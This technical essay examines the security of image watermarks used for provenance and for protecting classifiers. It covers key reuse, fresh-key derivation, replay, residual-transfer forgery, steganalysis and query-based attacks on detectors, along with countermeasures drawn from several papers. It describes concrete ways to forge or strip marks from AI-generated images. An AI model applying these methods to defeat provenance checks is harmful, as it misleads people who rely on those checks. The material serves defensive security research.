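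A watermark meant for provenance should survive adversarial edits, because an altered copy of an AI-generated image is still AI-generated. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's provenance system, which had marked over ten billion AI-generated images and video frames.

The training method could in principle be adapted to detect adversarial examples by including them among the malicious edits. The decoder would then have to distinguish attacks from JPEG damage of about the same size, even when the resulting pictures look alike. Like the digit classifier that Carlini and Wagner defeated, it might learn to detect only the attacks it was trained on and fail against an attacker with a copy of the decoder. The defence would therefore depend on keeping the decoder or its key secret.

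## Keeping the key secret and preventing forged marks

Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Sun and Yang follow it by publishing the 16 possible positions, the quantization steps and the embedding rule. Only the secret $S$, which has 18 bits per block, has to stay hidden.

Anyone who obtains $S$ can write valid bits into any picture. An attacker might learn about $S$ by comparing many marked pictures, by watching which pictures the detector accepts, or by stealing a camera or detector.

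### Why pictures should not share a secret

If a factory camera uses the same $S$ for every picture, the four carriers in a given block are always at the same positions, and the embedder leaves each one at or near a multiple of its quality-50 step. Other coefficients in a textured block land on such a multiple only occasionally. An attacker can therefore get a hint about which coefficients are carriers from one picture and identify them with little doubt from a few hundred.

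The watermark bits leak as well. The last digit of a carrier is $E = r \oplus w$. If $w$ never changes, $E$ either equals the reference digit $r$ in every picture or differs from it in every picture. Two unrelated digits would agree about half the time, so they have about a 1 in 500,000 chance of keeping the same relation through 20 pictures. Smooth areas reveal less, because most of their coefficients are zero in every picture. The XOR hinders an attacker who has one marked picture, but it can't protect a secret that the camera reuses.

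Knowing the positions alone would help an attacker. Sun and Yang's type 2 attacker had to preserve the digits at all 16 positions, but an attacker who knew which five matter could change the other 11 freely.

Researchers in steganography, the practice of hiding messages so that nobody suspects they exist, have also studied the mistake of reusing a key. Pibre, Pasquet and colleagues (2015), in *Deep learning is a good steganalysis tool when embedding key is reused*, hid messages in 40,000 small greyscale pictures with a single key and trained neural networks to tell the altered pictures from the originals. The networks made over 16% fewer errors than the best earlier method. They did better without pooling, a step that blurs exact positions, which makes sense if a reused key leaves traces in the same places. Pibre and colleagues warn that the mistake is easy to make, for example when using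 one publicly downloadable program.

### Detecting that a picture carries a mark

A fresh secret hides the watermark's bits, but not the fact that the picture carries a watermark. *Steganalysis of Semi-fragile Watermarking Systems Resistant to JPEG Compression* (Egorova and Fedoseev, 2020) trained a simple classifier to recognise five such systems. The classifier counts how many of a block's rounded DCT coefficients are odd and how many are not zero. In ordinary photographs, most of these coefficients are zero, and so even. Writing random bits into the last binary digits of chosen coefficients makes about half of them odd, so both counts rise.

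One of the five systems, by Lin and Chang, uses Sun and Yang's formula to replace the last digit. The classifier was right about 73% of the time with one bit per block, about 97% with two and about 100% with four, where guessing would score 50%. It was right less often on three other systems, at 84% to 85% with four bits per block. It did not detect the fifth, but Egorova and Fedoseev point out that an even simpler statistical test does.

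Sun and Yang also write four bits per block, so their watermark is probably easy to recognise too, though this depends partly on where the bits are placed. Accuracy fell from 100% to 69% when Egorova and Fedoseev put Lin and Chang's four bits into the lowest frequencies after the block average, where odd values are common anyway.

This kind of analysis can turn a static attacker into an adaptive one, who knows that there is a watermark to preserve, but it doesn't reveal the key or the bits. Egorova and Fedoseev's countermeasure picks positions at random, favouring those where natural pictures have many odd or non-zero values, and sets some other coefficients to zero to keep the counts natural. For Lin and Chang's system with four bits per block, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 63% and PSNR from 36.6 to 33.8 dB. Across the systems, the average PSNR loss was about 5 dB, which is a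 lot of image quality to lose to hide something that, by Kerckhoffs's principle, the attacker may know anyway.

### Deriving fresh secrets from one master key

The camera needs a new secret for every picture, but it doesn't have to store them all. It can compute each one from a master key $K$ and an identifier for the picture, such as a running number:

$$S_{\text{id}} = F(K,\ \text{id}\,\|\,1)\ \|\ F(K,\ \text{id}\,\|\,2)\ \|\ \cdots$$

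$F$ is a keyed function such as HMAC, whose output looks random to anyone without $K$. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels needs 14,112 secret bits, or 56 outputs of 256 bits each, while the master key can be as short as 32 bytes. An attacker who worked out the secret bits of one picture would learn nothing useful about those of the next. This protection requires that identifiers never repeat, so it would fail if a camera restarted its count after a power failure and reused them.

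The detector needs the identifier to find the bits, so the same watermark can't carry the identifier. The identifier isn't secret and can travel in the file's metadata. If a program strips the metadata in transit, the detector can keep its own count and try, say, the next 1,000 numbers. The chance that an unrelated secret matches by accident is below 1 in $10^{867}$, so a thousand attempts add almost no risk of a false match. If an attacker changes the identifier, the detector computes the wrong secret and rejects the picture.

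### Old pictures and copied digits

Generating new secrets doesn't invalidate old pictures. An attacker could record a marked picture of a flawless part and send it again, with its identifier, whenever a defective part passes the camera. Every bit would be correct, so the detector would accept it. A signature on the file has the same weakness.

To prevent this, the detector can accept only running numbers higher than the last one. If the network sometimes delivers pictures out of order, the detector can instead keep a short list of the recent numbers it has already seen. An attacker can still hold back a picture and deliver it late, so a self-driving car also needs a time limit or a random number. The detector sends the random number to the camera just before the exposure, and the camera includes it in the identifier.

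Sun and Yang's bits also do not depend on what the picture shows. In principle, an attacker could copy the low-order digits of a marked picture into a different one without knowing $S$, much as the type 2 attacker restores a picture's own digits. If the coefficients were evenly spread, the result would have a PSNR of only about 22 dB. A person would notice the damage, but a classifier might still recognise the object. Accepting each identifier only once makes this attack harder, because the attacker has to intercept the genuine picture and get the forgery to the detector first.

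### Stolen cameras and detectors

A thief who extracts the master key from a camera or a detector can forge marks. An operator can limit the damage by giving each camera its own key, which the detector computes from the master key and the camera's serial number. A thief who steals a camera can then extract only that camera's key, which the operator can block.

The detector can compute every camera's key, so it needs the best protection, such as a hardware module that calculates secrets without releasing the master key.

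A camera can also replace its key with a hash of that key at regular intervals and delete the old one. A thief who steals the current key then can't recover the keys used for earlier pictures, though those for later pictures remain exposed until the operator notices the theft. None of this helps if the thief uses the camera itself, because it will mark any picture it takes.

### Trained watermarks without a key

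Many trained watermarks don't have a key. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, found that Pixel Seal, Video Seal and TrustMark don't use one. Anyone who has the encoder can write any message into any picture. Such a watermark would not protect a classifier from an attacker who has the encoder and knows the expected message, because they could alter the picture before marking it.

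An operator could keep the networks secret, but would have to train new ones after a leak. Hiding only the decoder's last layer is not enough, because that layer is linear and an attacker who can mark pictures with messages of their choice can calculate it with ordinary algebra.

Gesny and Giboulot model the decoder as a set of parallel noisy channels, one for each bit. The encoder sends each bit $c_i$ as $+1$ or $-1$, and the decoder receives

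$$\tilde c_i = \varrho\, c_i + \sigma\, n_i$$

Here $n_i$ is normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, and $\varrho$ and $\sigma$ are the strengths of the signal and the noise. The decoder looks only at the sign, so it misreads a bit with probability $p = \Phi(-\varrho/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each channel can then carry $1 - h(p)$ bits reliably. (The printed formula lacks the subtraction from 1, but the reported values follow this version.)

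For Pixel Seal, $\varrho/\sigma$ was 3.07 in unaltered pictures and 2.21 after JPEG compression at quality 50, which gives 0.99 and 0.90 bits per channel. Even without noise, a channel that sends only $+1$ or $-1$ can carry at most one bit, so Pixel Seal's 256 channels can carry at most 256 bits. Its decoder computes a longer list of numbers internally, but much of it goes unused.

### A trained watermark with a key

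Gesny and Giboulot's own design, Secure Neural Watermarking (SNW), uses the whole list, which has 768 numbers, and adds a key. The key is a matrix $U$ whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. To embed a codeword $c$ of $M$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$, the encoder writes the vector $v$ into the picture, and the detector uses the same matrix to recover the codeword:

$$v = \frac{Uc}{\sqrt{M}}, \qquad U^{\top} v = \frac{c}{\sqrt{M}}$$

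The decoder recovers $v$ only approximately, so some signs are wrong. Because the networks learn to write and read any vector, whatever the key, the operator can publish the networks and change $U$ without retraining them.

The paper's introduction gives SNW a capacity of 656 bits, against 256 for the best existing system with the same network architecture. The second figure is the number of bits that Pixel Seal writes. The detailed results compare the capacities of both systems at a PSNR of 48 dB, where SNW could carry about 685 bits and Pixel Seal about 240. After JPEG compression at quality 50, the capacities were 643 bits for SNW and 224 for Pixel Seal, but after a crop to 50% Pixel Seal did better, with 144 bits to SNW's 102. All of these are theoretical limits that assume ideal error correction.

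Gesny and Giboulot describe SNW as "perfectly secure against PCA attacks". Principal component analysis (PCA) identifies directions in which data vary more or less than in others. If a watermark used only some directions, an attacker with enough marked pictures could use PCA to find them. SNW's full-length codewords spread the signal equally over all 768 directions, so no direction stands out, however many pictures the attacker has. Shorter codewords need added noise to fill the remaining directions. With 256-value codewords, two-thirds of the watermark's energy would go into that noise.

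The guarantee covers only methods based on variances and correlations. Codewords made of $+1$ and $-1$ leave other regularities, which other kinds of analysis might exploit. The guarantee also assumes that the pictures carry different codewords. If a camera always embedded the same codeword, $v$ would be the same in every picture, and an attacker could estimate it by averaging and reuse it without knowing $U$. SNW therefore needs fresh messages, just as Sun and Yang's scheme needs fresh secrets.

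### What a secret key cannot fix

Gesny and Giboulot treat key security and adversarial robustness as separate problems, though other researchers often treat them as one. An attacker who steals the key can write any message into any picture from then on, whereas an adversarial attack on the decoder alters one picture at a time, and the same alteration may not work on another.

They estimated how far each decoder's internal numbers can move relative to the size of a small change in the picture. The ratio was 1,079 for Pixel Seal, 595 for Video Seal and 120 for TrustMark, but 1 for Broken Arrows, an older watermark that uses a fixed mathematical transform. Sun and Yang's DCT also has a ratio of 1. The scale of a network's output affects the ratio, so it isn't an exact ranking. Still, it helps explain why tiny changes can mislead trained decoders, and adding a key doesn't make the network less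 sensitive to them.

SNW's key doesn't make it a good detector of adversarial examples either. Its reported capacity implies that about 1.4% of the bits are wrong in an unaltered picture and 2.4% after compression at quality 50. A slight blur made almost no difference. Gesny and Giboulot built SNW to survive changes, so an adversarial change would probably leave the mark readable too.

### Robust marks are easier to forge

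The difference between a marked picture and its original is called the residual. If the message is readable from the residual alone, an attacker can add the residual to another picture and forge a mark without the key. In the first version of SNW, 86.5 bits were still readable after such a transfer. Further training against this attack reduced that to 0.2 bits without lowering the capacity.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*, found that training a watermark to survive noise makes this problem worse. They imagined a service that puts each user's personal 100-bit message into all of that user's pictures. An attacker has one marked picture, estimates its residual by filtering, and adds it to a picture of their own. The table gives the share of the victim's bits that the decoder then read from the forgery:

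| Watermark and pictures | Ordinary training | Training with noise and distortions |
|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp, everyday scenes | 68% | 95% |
| StegaStamp, faces | 83% | 100% |
| HiDDeN, everyday scenes | 53% | 63% |
| HiDDeN, faces | 55% | 69% |

HiDDeN's figures are lower partly because its decoder is weaker and read only 83% to 89% of the bits even in genuine pictures. The increase probably occurs because a decoder trained on noisy pictures learns to find the message under almost anything, including the content of an unrelated picture.

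Zhang and colleagues also showed that an attacker with access to the marking service can recover most of the message. With robust training, the share of StegaStamp bits recovered correctly rose from 83% to 97% on everyday scenes and from 76% to 98% on faces.

The W-IR defence adds a penalty during training when the message can be read from the residual. For the two watermarks trained with distortions, it lowered the average share of forged bits only from 78% to 76%, and the share of recovered bits from 83% to 73%. StegaStamp's forged faces still carried 95% of the victim's bits. In a version with mathematically guaranteed resistance to noise, the share of forged bits fell more, from 77% to 69%. But training that version with noise had already reduced image quality before the penalty was added, lowering average PSNR from 32.6 to 24.1 dB.

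Giving each picture a separate message stops attackers from recognising which pictures belong to the same user, but Zhang and colleagues note that forgery remains possible because a forger can copy the picture's identifier along with its residual. They also consider using HMAC to compute the message from the original picture, but then the checker needs the original too, which it would not with a running number.

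Sun and Yang's watermark resists simple residual transfer because the change that gives one coefficient the right last digit will usually give another coefficient the wrong one. About half of the bits in the forgery would be wrong.

### Tying the mark to the content

*SemBind* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) prevents transfers by making the watermark depend on what the picture shows. It works with diffusion models whose watermark is in the starting noise. A trained network, the masker, turns a picture into a string of bits. These strings are similar for pictures from the same prompt and unrelated for pictures from different prompts.

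Before generating the final picture, the provider makes an unmarked one from the same prompt and computes its string. The provider then uses a secret key to spread the string over the starting noise, flipping the signs of some values. The detector computes the string from the picture it receives and flips the signs back. Few signs are wrong if the content is the same, but different content leaves so many wrong that the message becomes unreadable.

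The researchers tested two kinds of forgery. Imprinting adjusts an unrelated photograph until it appears to come from the marked noise, while reprompting uses that noise to generate a new picture. The table gives the share of forgeries that the detector accepted when the forger had the same image model as the provider:

| Watermark | Imprinting | Imprinting, with SemBind | Reprompting | Reprompting, with SemBind |
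|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 100% | 2% | 99% | 54% |
| Gaussian Shading | 100% | 7% | 100% | 60% |
| PRC | 100% | 25% | 95% | 51% |
| Gaussian Shading++ | 100% | 49% | 91% | 43% |

When the forger used a different model, SemBind let through at most 13% of imprinted pictures. But half of the reprompted pictures in the table still passed, so SemBind reduces forgery without preventing it.

Picture quality hardly changed, but the provider has to train the masker and generate two pictures for every one it delivers. The watermark also became somewhat less robust. Average detection on pictures altered by compression, blur and similar changes fell from 99.5% to 94.0% for PRC and from 97.3% to 93.2% for Gaussian Shading++. The other two watermarks lost less than one percentage point.

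SemBind can't mark camera photographs because they have no starting noise. Its masker also gives similar strings to pictures with similar content, and an adversarial example usually looks just like the original. Tying a mark to the content this way stops someone from moving it to another scene, but not from slightly altering the original picture.

### Answers that guide an attacker

A watermark detector is a classifier with two classes, "accept" and "reject". Quiring, Arp and Rieck pointed this out in *Forgotten Siblings* (2018) and used it to transfer attacks and defences between watermarking and machine learning. In both fields, an attacker who sees only yes-or-no answers can look for the boundary between them and then for a small change that crosses it.

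They demonstrated this on Broken Arrows by training a neural network to imitate its detector, using 40,000 pictures, half of them marked with one key. They then altered 250 other marked pictures to mislead the imitation, checking the results against the real detector. The real detector missed the watermark in all 250, and the average PSNR was 39 dB. Someone attacking Sun and Yang's system would instead want the detector to accept a picture, but could also learn from its decisions. If a picture already has 31 wrong bits, one more makes the detector reject it, so each decision reveals a little about which coefficients matter.

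Fresh secrets and single-use identifiers greatly limit what an attacker can learn from the detector's answers. If the detector gives only one answer for each identifier, the attacker learns at most one bit about each secret and can't use that bit to refine the same picture. But someone can use up an identifier by sending junk data under it, and the detector will then refuse the genuine picture. Keeping the answers private is less reliable, since a stopped production line may reveal them.

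For detectors that must handle repeated queries about the same picture, Quiring and colleagues tested adding a second model that recognises plausible versions of a marked picture, such as brighter or compressed ones. Any other input gets a random answer, which confuses an attacker probing with strange inputs. On 50 pictures, a standard attack succeeded every time without the defence, 6% of the time with loose settings and never with stricter ones. Two of the stricter settings caused no false alarms.

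However, they didn't adapt the attack to the defence. The second model needs examples based on the picture it protects, but a detector in front of a classifier constantly receives new photographs. The detector would also have to reject implausible pictures outright, because a random answer would sometimes let one through.

Another approach combines the results of several detectors, each checking a random part of the image. Quiring and colleagues reviewed this idea but didn't test it. Earlier watermarking research had found that randomness slows attackers but doesn't stop them, because they can repeat their queries until they find the pattern.

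The detector can also monitor the queries it receives, because an attacker looking for the boundary sends many inputs close to it and honest users rarely do. Watermarking researchers developed this defence, and Quiring and colleagues tested it on decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, against an attack that copies the tree. The attack recovered all five trees completely without monitoring, but the system with monitoring blocked the attacker after they had recovered 9% to 20% of each tree. When the attacker hid each real query among 40 random ones, they recovered the smallest tree completely but only 8% to 48% of the others. An attacker who also had half of the training data recovered all five.

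Sun and Yang's detector could monitor the bit error rate in the same way and raise an alarm when a camera's pictures often come close to the 0.01 threshold. Legitimate pictures should rarely do so after one recompression, but after two their average error rate is already close to the threshold, which would make an attack hard to distinguish from ordinary traffic.
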